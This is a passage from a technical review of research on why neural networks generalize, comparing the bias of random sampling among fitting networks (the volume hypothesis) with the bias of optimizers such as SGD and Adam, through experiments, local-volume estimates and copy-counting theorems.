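| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 8.4 |

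Three networks, two datasets and two training methods give twelve comparisons. The gap shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 training images, and in eight between 300 and 600. It grew in the other four, by 4.3 points in one and by about a point or less in the rest. Accuracy often varied by several points between training runs, so these increases may be noise.

Full-batch training did better than small batches in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training set size. The advantage over random sampling must therefore come mainly from some part of the training procedure other than the noise in SGD, such as following the gradient.

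Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture has more influence as data accumulate. The trend supports this, but the "diminishing advantage" of training was still large with 600 MNIST images, when the typical fitting network had a test error of 25.0% and full-batch training had 11.5%. With 30 images, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage grew. The ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST, from about 1.7 to 1.4, and on MNIST when training used small batches.

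Part of the gap's shrinkage in percentage points is also expected, because two accuracies that both rise towards 100% must eventually get closer. These results don't show whether the gap would close with the full 60,000 training images.

In every case, the volume of fitting networks also became more concentrated around one test accuracy as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues take this as a sign that architectural bias is becoming dominant. But on MNIST the volume concentrated around 75%, well below the accuracy that training reached. We don't know how rare the trained networks' accuracy was among fitting networks, because the walks covered a range of only ten percentage points around the peak. For the base network on MNIST, the trained accuracy was outside that range.

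### Conflicting results on width

Doubling the width raised the accuracy of random sampling by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 0.1 points in the sixth. Unlike Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check results, this suggests that width can improve the prior, though the improvement is small compared with the remaining gap. In Zhang's spiral experiments, by contrast, wider networks had worse typical solutions and deeper networks had better ones.

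There isn't much basis for a general claim about how width affects the prior until someone changes the architecture, the task and the kind of weights one at a time.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues offer their results as a way to reconcile the guess-and-check experiments, where SGD did much better than random sampling, with those of Yang and colleagues, where it did worse. They describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large training sets. But the MNIST experiment used only 250 images, fewer than two of the three training set sizes that Pakman and colleagues tested, and Zhang's experiment used 40 points. Typical networks did better than trained ones in both, so the number of training examples can't be the whole explanation.

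The number of weights per example may be more important. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had about 1.4 weights per training image, so it was barely overparameterized. Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 2,500 weights per image with the smallest training set and 127 with the largest. An effect of this ratio would fit both the shrinking gap in Pakman and colleagues' experiments and the fading advantage of typical networks as Yang and colleagues increased the width. But doubling the width had no consistent effect on Pakman and colleagues' gaps, so this explanation is only a conjecture.

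The experiment's binary weights could also exaggerate the optimizer's advantage. In simple binary networks, most solutions are isolated and generalize worse than those in the rare dense clusters that learning algorithms find. If the same is true of Pakman and colleagues' networks, random sampling would do worse than it would with continuous weights. The researchers acknowledge that their networks differ from ordinary ones and say they aim to isolate basic geometric effects.

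Isolated solutions would also make the volumes harder to estimate. The walks never visited networks with more than five training errors, so a walk could have trouble getting from one group of solutions to another if the route passed through such networks. It could visit every accuracy level equally often and still miss many of the networks at each level.

### The volume around a single trained network

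An approach that needs less computation starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of the surrounding weight space in which networks behave in nearly the same way. This *local volume* is practical to estimate even for a language model. It differs from the volumes above, which include every network that fits the training data and has a given test accuracy, wherever its weights are.

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose used this approach in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They measured how far they could move from the trained weights in random directions before the network's predictions changed by more than a small threshold. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance in each direction. To avoid infinite volumes, they counted each point in proportion to its probability density under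 the distribution used to draw the network's starting weights.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would land in this region. The exact number isn't reliable. Because the model has about 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes more than 10^130,000 times as much volume. The longest directions therefore dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them, so the estimate is nearly always too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close they are to the true value.

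They then compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, because the poisoning slowed its learning. Local volume generally falls as a network learns, so it is a poor guide to generalization unless the networks fit the training data equally well.

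The odds of training ending in a given low-loss region depend on both the region's volume and how strongly the optimizer is biased towards it, so even accurate volumes would only partly answer the question. Scherlis and Belrose propose a weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which differences in volume only have to matter more than the optimizer's bias. But they measured only the volumes, so they can't tell whether this is true. They suggest instead estimating how much of the space of starting weights leads to a given result, which would measure the optimizer's bias directly.

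### How local volume changes with data

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. For example, they trained fully connected networks on 60 or 60,000 MNIST images, then measured the local volume of each using only the loss on the 60 images, which both kinds of network fitted. The networks trained on 60,000 images had much smaller local volumes than those trained on 60, but higher test accuracy (97.7% compared with 67.5%).

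A large local volume doesn't guarantee good generalization. With 60 images, excellent solutions exist, but they occupy small regions, which may be why training doesn't find them. When Fan and colleagues added more images, networks that hadn't trained on those images quickly stopped fitting the data, and their volume shrank sharply. The better networks lost volume more slowly. On the image datasets, when volume was measured on a given amount of data, networks trained on that amount always had more local volume than networks trained on more.

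The volumes shrank fairly regularly as the training set grew. Ten times as much data shortened the longest distance r by about a third for the fully connected MNIST network and by about 18% for a convolutional network. Architectures that did better with little data tended to lose volume more slowly as the data increased.

On two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, networks trained on less data sometimes had less local volume than those trained on more. The differences were about as large as the variation between random starts. Fan and colleagues point out that these cases don't necessarily contradict the volume hypothesis, which concerns the total volume of solutions that generalize similarly. For example, if one region of solutions that generalize poorly has a volume of 1,000, and a million regions of solutions that generalize well have a volume of 1 each,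 the good regions together have 1,000 times the volume of the poor one.

This reply is correct, but it limits what local volume can show. If the networks that training finds have large local volumes, that appears to support the volume hypothesis. But small local volumes wouldn't rule it out, because there might be many of them. To test the hypothesis, we need an estimate of the total volume, as in the Wang–Landau experiments.

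Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, may be an example of the difference. Networks can fit the training examples early but become accurate on new ones only much later, which researchers call *grokking*. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, local volume fell steadily over this long period while test accuracy rose. Judged by local volume alone, training moved from a larger region of solutions that generalize poorly to a smaller region of solutions that generalize well.

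But *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used the Wang–Landau method on addition modulo 67 and found that typical low-loss networks could reach 100% test accuracy. The experiment used 2,244 training examples and a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights, whose overall size was kept fixed. Fan and colleagues used a different network without that constraint, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, both results could hold for the same network if good solutions occupy many small regions, or large regions that straight lines from one point mostly miss because of their shape.

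Zhang, Chan and colleagues also trained the same transformer with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and it too reached 100% test accuracy. But the two networks' weights were very different. In one attention matrix, the typical network effectively used about 97 independent directions, while the trained network used about two. The researchers then made both networks memorize 500 new, randomly labeled examples while continuing to train them on the original examples. Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the trained network, but only to about 95% for the typical one.

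They repeated the memorization ten times but started from only one network of each kind, so the size of the difference may not be typical. Claim B concerns the functions that networks compute, and both networks gave the same answers on the test set, so this doesn't contradict that claim. But the result means that an optimizer can find the same function as random sampling and still end at unusual weights, which can affect what the network does when training continues.

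## Theorems about randomly chosen networks that fit the data

Experiments can measure the volume of good solutions only in small networks or with small training sets. Several theorems cover networks of any size, provided that a much smaller network could have produced the correct labels. They also partly fill a gap in the argument from algorithmic information theory. That argument limits the volume of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that simple functions have any volume.

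### Counting the copies of a small network

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. The teacher exists only in the proof, so nobody has to find or train it. Suppose each weight can take Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student can compute the teacher's function by using a few of its neurons to copy the teacher and setting the outgoing weights of the rest to zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons then have no effect and can take any values, so a vast number of weight settings compute the same function.

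For example, a student network could have 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and no thresholds, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. The teacher has only 2 hidden neurons.

| Weights in the student | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Into the 2 copying neurons | 20 | Must match the teacher |
| Out of the 2 copying neurons | 2 | Must match the teacher |
| Out of the 98 spare neurons | 98 | Must be zero |
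| Into the 98 spare neurons | 980 | None |

Only 120 of the 1,100 weights have to take particular values. The probability p that random weights copy the teacher is therefore at least 3^(−120), or about 10^(−57). If every weight had to take a particular value, p would be 3^(−1,100), or about 10^(−525). Other pairs of neurons could also copy the teacher, which raises p by a factor of up to 9,900, but this hardly matters on a logarithmic scale.

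All settings of the student's weights are equally likely, so the bias comes entirely from this redundancy. Buzaglo and colleagues compare it to a random string of bits that a computer reads as a program, ignoring everything after the first "END". In a string of 1,000 bits, a program that takes up 20 bits leaves 980 free, so it has a probability of at least 2^(−20). A program that takes up all 1,000 bits leaves none free, so it has no such advantage. The machine described earlier, which uses its first 128 bits as answers and ignores the rest, is also redundant, but it has the same number of spare bits for every function, so it has no bias.

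### From the number of copies to the error

Guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability of drawing a copy of the teacher, because a copy always fits the training data. The draws don't depend on the data, so we can imagine listing 1/p random networks before collecting any examples.

As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a network with error ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that any network on the list with an error of ε or more fits all the examples is therefore at most

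(1/p) × e^(−εn).

This is small once εn is well above ln(1/p). Ignoring constants, the error of the network that guess-and-check returns is therefore at most about

ln(1/p) / n.

In the example, ln(1/p) is 120 × ln 3, or about 132, so with 10,000 training examples the error is at most about 1.3%. The same calculation with all 1,100 weights gives a bound of 12%. Pakman and colleagues describe the list as an effective set of hypotheses whose size depends on p, not on the number of weights.

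The full proof has to allow for some bad luck, since a list of exactly 1/p networks might not include a copy. For an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it requires

n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar rate for the average error of the posterior. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that networks drawn from it rarely have high error. In the example, for nearly all training sets of 10,000 examples, networks with an error above 5% make up less than 10^(−26) of the volume that fits the data. This proves the volume hypothesis for tasks with a small enough teacher network.

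### Deeper networks and real images

In a deeper network, the copying neurons must also have zero weights on signals from spare neurons in the previous layer. If the student's layers have 1,000 neurons and the teacher's have 10, copying the teacher fixes about 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of the million weights between two layers. This number is lower if each neuron has a parameter that scales its incoming signal, as in some normalization methods. Setting a spare neuron's scale and threshold to zero switches it off, so only about 10 × 10 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,100 values have to be right.

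Buzaglo and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to calculate how small a teacher would have to be in practice. They assumed that each weight has only four possible values, which lowers accuracy only slightly. For the guarantee to match an error of 30% for the image classifier ResNet-18, there would have to be a perfect teacher with one eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 weights.

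Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, and that ordinary training might fail to find a small perfect network even if one existed. They also prove a version of the theorem for imperfect teachers, but the number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Random logical formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, applies the same reasoning to random logical formulas, built as trees of AND and OR gates. An earlier theorem gives the probability that a large random tree computes a particular function of v binary inputs as at least

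¼ × (1/(8v))^L,

where L is the number of gates in the smallest tree for that function. A million-gate tree can compute a simple function because most of its gates may have no effect. For example, anything joined by AND to an expression that is always 0 is irrelevant.

For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each, Berchenko estimates that guess-and-check would avoid overfitting if about 350,000 gates were enough to compute the right answers. This estimate ignores the constants in the proof, which lower the limit to about 79,000 gates for doing better than chance and about 12,000 for 90% accuracy. These are still large formulas, so the result covers far more than trivial rules.

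Berchenko also concludes that good generalization doesn't depend on the optimizer, but the proof covers only guess-and-check. Berchenko says that the paper doesn't address standard optimizers, yet treats gradient descent and guess-and-check as leading to the same Gaussian process for very wide networks. The two can differ noticeably, as the mismatch between the neural tangent kernel and the NNGP posterior on MNIST showed.

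### When some labels are wrong

If some training labels are wrong, a copy of the teacher no longer fits the data, and any network that does must also memorize the wrong labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1.

Their proof builds a fitting network from two parts. One part copies the teacher, and the other outputs 1 for the training examples with flipped labels and 0 for the rest. The exclusive-or of the two outputs then gives the noisy labels. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the memorizing part needs about n × H(q) weights, where

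H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the number of bits per example that it takes to record which labels are wrong. For 10,000 examples with 10% wrong labels, that is about 4,700 weights.

Let p be the probability that random weights fit the noisy training set. Since the memorizing part grows with the training set, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to n, and dividing it by n no longer gives an error bound that shrinks to zero. Harel and colleagues proved that if a fraction q of the labels are wrong, the average error for large n is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(q)), where H is the binary entropy in bits. This is 28% when q is 10%. If the labeling mistakes are independent of the inputs, the error approaches 2q(1 − q), or 18%.

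These errors are measured against new labels that contain the same kind of mistakes, so even the teacher would have an error of 10%. Against the correct labels, the 18% becomes 10%. Memorizing the mistakes therefore does some harm but doesn't ruin the network, a pattern researchers call *tempered overfitting*.

The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. The inputs must be binary, and the network needs at least 16 layers, each wider than about n^(3/4), where n is the number of training examples. The total number of neurons must also be small compared with n. With 10,000 examples, n^(3/4) is 1,000, so 15 hidden layers would already have more neurons than there are examples. The theorem is therefore useful only for much larger training sets.

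### Why continuous weights are harder

Counting copies doesn't work directly when weights are continuous, because a continuous random weight has zero probability of taking any exact value. In the example with 1,100 weights, a copy needs exactly the right values for 120 of them. Buzaglo and colleagues avoided this problem in two-layer networks by assuming that the training inputs lie at least a minimum angle from the teacher's boundaries. For data without a built-in margin, the angle was so small that the guarantee was no better than for discrete weights.

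Madhow and Wang solved the problem for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. They count approximate copies, which do have volume, and divide the student's weights into three groups:

- **Copied weights** must lie in a small interval around the small network's values.
- **Suppressing weights** keep the spare neurons off. The weights from copying neurons to spare neurons must be close to zero, and the spare neurons' thresholds must be strongly negative, so that their ReLUs always output zero.
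- **Free weights** carry signals out of the spare neurons. Since these signals are always zero, the weights can take any value in the range.

Let the student have width W and depth D, and the small network width w and depth d. Each layer of the student has about wW restricted weights, so the student has about wWD in total. Each restricted weight lowers the logarithm of the volume by an amount that depends on how narrow the weight's interval must be.

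The small network's depth matters because a slight change in a weight can grow from layer to layer. If each layer multiplies a disturbance by 10, the intervals must be about 10^d times narrower than the error we can tolerate in the output. The logarithm of that factor is proportional to d, so the guarantee becomes, apart from constants and logarithms,

error ≤ wdWD / n.

"Error" here means the share of new inputs for which the output is wrong by more than a fixed tolerance. If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, then wdWD is 300,000, while the student has about 10 million weights. The guarantee therefore becomes informative at several hundred thousand examples, well below the number of weights. Some small networks are less sensitive to changes in their weights, and for these the factor d can nearly disappear.

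Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt m of the training labels. They add a part to the small network that produces a narrow bump at each corrupted example, changing the output there but not at the other training examples. The guarantee becomes W(wD + m)d/n.

If a constant share q of the labels is wrong, this guarantee levels off at an error of about Wq, where W is the network's width. For a network of width 1,000, that reaches 100% when one label in a thousand is wrong, even before counting constants. The result covers continuous weights, unlike the theorem by Harel and colleagues, but it is much weaker for wide networks. It also holds only over a range of training set sizes, because a factor of log n eventually makes it useless.

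### Where width defeats guess-and-check

All of these guarantees for neural networks weaken as the student gets wider. That could be a limitation of the proofs, which only give upper limits on the error. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one setting, increasing the width does make guess-and-check fail to generalize.

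The setting is *matrix factorization*, in which a learner tries to recover a hidden table of numbers from too few measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the table's entries. Many tables fit the measurements, so the learner must prefer some kind of structure, usually low rank. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. For example, if the first row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, any number could fill the missing entry, but only 6 gives a table of rank one.

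The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices, W_d ⋯ W_1, sometimes with an activation function between them. This is a simple neural network whose width is the size of the inner matrices. The test uses only combinations of entries that are orthogonal to every training measurement. The training data alone don't constrain these combinations, so the learner can do well only if it is biased toward the right structure.

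Wide networks lose that preference. In a two-layer network of width k, each entry of the table is a sum of k random terms. If k is 1, the table always has rank one, so three entries of a 2 × 2 table determine the fourth. As k grows, the entries approach independent normal variables, for the same reason that wide networks approach the NNGP. The three known entries then provide no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check becomes no better on the test than a random draw that ignores the training data. With normally distributed weights, any remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

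Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the differences. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio after 20 layers is more than 3,000, so the product is very close to rank one. If the hidden table also has rank one, nearly all the random tables that fit the measurements are close to the right one. The probability that guess-and-check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is now the number of layers.

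For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on a 2023 theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie. When training starts from tiny weights, the strongest directions in the data grow first. Gradient descent can therefore fit the measurements with a table of nearly the right low rank before the other directions grow.

| Result | Activation | Hidden table | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check falls to chance with width | Anti-symmetric, such as linear or tanh | Low rank | Almost any symmetric distribution |
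| Gradient descent generalizes at any width | Linear, two layers | Low rank | Normal and extremely small |
| Guess-and-check becomes perfect with depth | Linear | Rank one, with a fixed overall size | Normal, rescaled to give the product that size |

The last two results also require the measurements to approximately preserve the size of low-rank tables, so that two very different low-rank tables can't give nearly the same measurements.

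The theorems don't compare gradient descent and guess-and-check under the same conditions. The theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink with the width k as k^(−27/2), which is about 3 × 10^(−14) at a width of 10. The theorem for guess-and-check keeps the scale of the weights fixed, apart from the usual adjustment for width. It also fixes how closely the network must fit the data before letting the width grow, so guess-and-check might do better if a closer fit were required at each width.

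Experiments with rank-one 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements agreed with the theorems. With linear and tanh activations, guess-and-check did worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper, while gradient descent did well throughout. Guess-and-check followed the same pattern with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover, but gradient descent did worse in the width experiment than it had with the other activations.

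Depth helps here because it makes the prior match the hidden table. A very deep product is almost always close to rank one, so if the hidden table had rank two, random draws would rarely fit the measurements.

### Why the theorems are compatible

The copy-counting guarantees apply when there are enough examples for a given width, while Alexander and colleagues fix the measurements and let the width grow. In the two-neuron teacher example, each extra student neuron adds another outgoing weight that must be zero. With 1,000 training examples, the upper bound on the error reaches 50%, or chance level, at about 435 hidden neurons, so beyond that width copy-counting does not rule out that guess-and-check fails.

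More data can't solve the problem in matrix factorization. A 5 × 5 table has only 25 entries, so 25 independent measurements determine all of them and leave nothing to test. The number of independent measurements therefore can't keep increasing as the network gets wider.

The tests also differ. Copy-counting assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, whereas the matrix test includes only directions that the measurements missed. The NNGP kernel between every training measurement and every test direction is zero, so the training data don't change the posterior's predictions on the test. Images of digits resemble one another, so the kernel between them is informative. This is why an infinitely wide network could do well on MNIST, even though infinite width prevents generalization in matrix factorization.

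The results on depth don't conflict either. The upper bound of wdWD/n on the error rises with the student's depth D, but the error itself can still fall.

### What this leaves open about SGD

Buzaglo and colleagues point out that when bad solutions have an exponentially small share of the volume, a training method can generalize badly only if it is strongly biased towards them. In the case with 10,000 examples, SGD would have to favour functions with errors above 5% by a factor of more than 10^26 to end at such a function half the time. This makes bad generalization seem unlikely, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Some learning algorithms for binary perceptrons do reliably find solutions that are exponentially outnumbered, though those solutions tend to generalize well.

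Even if SGD has no such harmful bias, copy-counting doesn't show that SGD matches the posterior. A guarantee of at most 1.3% error is compatible with an error of 1% for guess-and-check and 0.1% for SGD, and the theorem wouldn't explain that tenfold difference.

The matrix factorization example proves that gradient descent can be necessary for generalization, but not that image classifiers need it. In the image experiments, the accuracy of random sampling didn't fall to chance as networks got wider. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, its disadvantage relative to gradient descent generally shrank with more data, as one would expect if random sampling needs more data to compensate for greater width. But the theorems don't predict how much data that would take for real images, because nobody knows the size of the smallest network that could label them correctly.

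## Experiments that change the optimizer, learning rate or batch size

If we change the optimizer but keep the architecture and the distribution of random weights, the Bayesian posterior stays the same. Any consistent difference in what the trained networks predict must come from training. Few of these experiments estimated the posterior, so most can show that two training methods differ but not which is closer to sampling from the posterior.

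### Large and small batches

Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues started much of this work with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017). According to Mingard and colleagues, its main result was that networks trained with small batches generalized better than identical networks trained with large ones, by up to 5%. The small-batch solutions also tended to lie in flatter minima of the loss. One popular explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients moves the weights out of sharp minima, and that solutions in flat minima generalize better.

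The second half of that explanation has a weakness. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the flatness of a solution without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the loss is zero and its steepest curvature is 2. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the steepest curvature is about 100. So common measures of flatness can't by themselves determine how well a function generalizes, although they might still help predict which solutions SGD reaches.

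Changing the batch size changes the number of updates as well as the noise. With 10,000 training examples, a batch size of 32 gives 313 updates per pass through the data, while a batch size of 512 gives 20. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry argued that large batches do worse largely because they allow fewer updates. They and others found that a higher learning rate or longer training could produce much the same improvement as smaller batches.

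### Training without gradient noise

Later work tested whether the noise in SGD is necessary. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the full training set at every step. Full-batch training did about as well as SGD once they adjusted the training recipe and added an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient.

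The choice of penalty comes from a calculation by Barrett and Dherin in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021). Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it doesn't quite follow the path of steepest descent on the loss L. It stays closer to the path of steepest descent on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. For example, take the loss θ²/2, start at θ = 1 and use a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent lands at 0.8. Following the steepest path on the original loss for the same time would end at 0.819, and on the modified loss at 0.803.

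A larger learning rate therefore acts like a stronger penalty on large gradients, even without noise. With small batches, a similar penalty applies to each batch's gradient separately, so it also discourages weights at which the gradients of different batches point in different directions. Geiping and colleagues added this second effect explicitly to full-batch training.

Their result shows that these networks don't need random noise to generalize, but the optimizer may still contribute, because the penalty imitates something SGD does automatically. Pascanu and colleagues cite work by Fort and colleagues in which a penalty that ignored the gradients could not easily replace the optimizer's effect. In earlier comparisons, full-batch gradient descent generalized nearly as well as SGD. From this, Mingard and colleagues conclude only that if the optimizer is what makes networks generalize, plain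 gradient descent must already have most of the necessary bias.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) found that large learning rates can make the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so that the loss stops falling for a while. During this plateau, the noise in SGD gradually pushed networks towards solutions that used fewer features. The effect was stronger when the large learning rate was kept for longer. This is direct evidence that the optimizer is biased towards a kind of simplicity, even without an explicit penalty. But networks that use fewer features don't always predict better, and the study didn't compare its networks with the posterior.

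### Seven ways to train the same network

Mingard and colleagues' 2021 experiments are more useful for Claim B because they compared several training settings with one posterior. They used the same MNIST network and 100 test images as their main experiment, but with cross-entropy loss. RMSprop, like Adam, scales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients.

| Optimizer | Batch size | Mean test error | After 64 more passes |
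|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |
| Adam, fourfold learning rate | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the error. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 brought the error back to almost exactly its value at a batch size of 128 with the original learning rate. The experiment can't separate the noise explanation from the one based on the number of updates, because both predict this result. The temperature in Smith and Le's argument depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and that ratio is the same in the two settings. The number of updates could also explain the match, since a quarter as many steps, each four times as long, could cover about the same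 distance.

The probabilities of finding each function matched less closely than the average errors did. When Mingard and colleagues compared batch sizes of 128 and 512, using the same learning rate gave better agreement across the whole range of functions, while the fourfold learning rate gave better agreement only for the most common ones. The most common functions largely determine the average error, so two training methods can have nearly equal errors and still differ in how often they find the rarer functions.

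The trend reversed with squared-error loss. Adam generalized better with a batch size of 128 than with 32, because it more often found a few accurate functions that had high posterior probability. The effect therefore also depends on the loss function, and neither more noise nor more updates always improves generalization.

The choice of optimizer mattered about as much as batch size. Adagrad made 2.6 times as many errors as RMSprop, and still more than twice as many after both had trained for another 64 passes. Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128, so the full combination of settings is more informative than the optimizer alone.

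Tuning could explain much of this. Mingard and colleagues mostly used their software's default settings, and they warn that the results don't show RMSprop is better in general. A fourfold change in Adam's learning rate moved the error by half a percentage point, about a third of the gap between Adagrad and RMSprop. But tuning doesn't reconcile the results with Claim B, because the untuned optimizers all fitted the training data and the posterior was the same for each of them, so at most one of these distributions could match it exactly.

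The differences are also small in absolute terms. An error of 1.13% on 100 images means about one mistake per network, and 2.67% means between two and three. The optimizers may differ mainly in how their networks classify the few ambiguous digits. Each average comes from many thousands of runs, so it is precise for these 100 images, but another test set could give quite different numbers. In a separate experiment with 50 test images, one hard digit noticeably raised the average error.

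### Starting from a bad solution

The experiments so far started from ordinary random weights. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) instead trained image classifiers on randomly labelled data first, then switched to the correct labels and continued with plain SGD. These networks fit all the correct labels but did much worse on test images than networks that started from random weights.

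A likely reason is that plain SGD changes the network little once the network fits the training labels. A network that has memorized random labels computes a very irregular function. It can then learn the correct labels for the training images while keeping much of that irregularity on other inputs, as happened with Optimizer 1 in the toy example with two pictures.

The damage disappeared when Liu and colleagues used explicit regularization, such as data augmentation and a penalty on large weights. These methods keep changing the weights after the network has fitted the labels, so training can leave the bad region.

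This experiment is consistent with Claim B, which concerns training from random starts, but it contradicts the stronger idea that almost any method of fitting the data will end at a function that generalizes. The architecture and the correct labels were the same in both cases, and bad solutions presumably occupied the same small share of weight space, but SGD reached them because it started nearby. The architecture explanation therefore depends on the random start, and the scale of the starting weights can matter too, as the guess-and-check experiments showed.

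### Adam and SGD

Most practitioners now train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, while SGD remains common for images. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that SGD is more biased toward simple functions than Adam is. The simplicity bias in this study comes from training, not from the prior.

Their explanation begins with how each method uses the gradient. Suppose the gradient is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another. Gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam rescales the gradients, so it moves both weights by about the same amount. Features with weak gradients therefore develop much faster under Adam than under gradient descent. Without its running averages, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, and theorists call this version signGD.

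Vasudeva and colleagues proved that this can change the final function. Their data have two useful coordinates, x₁ and x₂. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. They showed that gradient descent with infinitely small steps points every neuron along x₁, which gives the straight boundary. SignGD also uses x₂, and in an idealized case its network answers according to the sign of

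3x₁ + |x₂|.

The straight boundary classifies the point x₁ = −0.1, x₂ = 0.6 as "left", while the bent one classifies it as "right" because −0.3 + 0.6 is positive. The bent boundary has a lower test error under certain conditions on the clusters.

The theorems assume unlimited training data, a fixed output layer and a simplified loss. With unlimited data there is no gap between training and test error, and Vasudeva and colleagues describe the setting as underparameterized. The theorems show that different optimizers can lead to different functions, but they don't cover the case where many functions fit the same finite training set.

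In most of these experiments, the training set contains a *spurious feature*, which is easy to use and usually agrees with the label but isn't what the task is about. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

| Task | Point of comparison | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Training loss of 0.005 | Accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
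| Digit above a photograph | Up to 500 passes | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | Best validation result | Worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | Best validation result | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Best validation result | Worst-group accuracy | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Best validation result | Worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |
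| 50-bit strings | Lowest shared training loss | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

On the cluster data, full-batch Adam beat full-batch gradient descent by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of test accuracy, including when their training losses were similar. Adam's boundary is visibly bent, but few test points fall where it differs from gradient descent's. Minibatch noise can't explain the difference between the boundaries, since both methods used full batches. When Vasudeva and colleagues used small batches, Adam's boundary became less bent.

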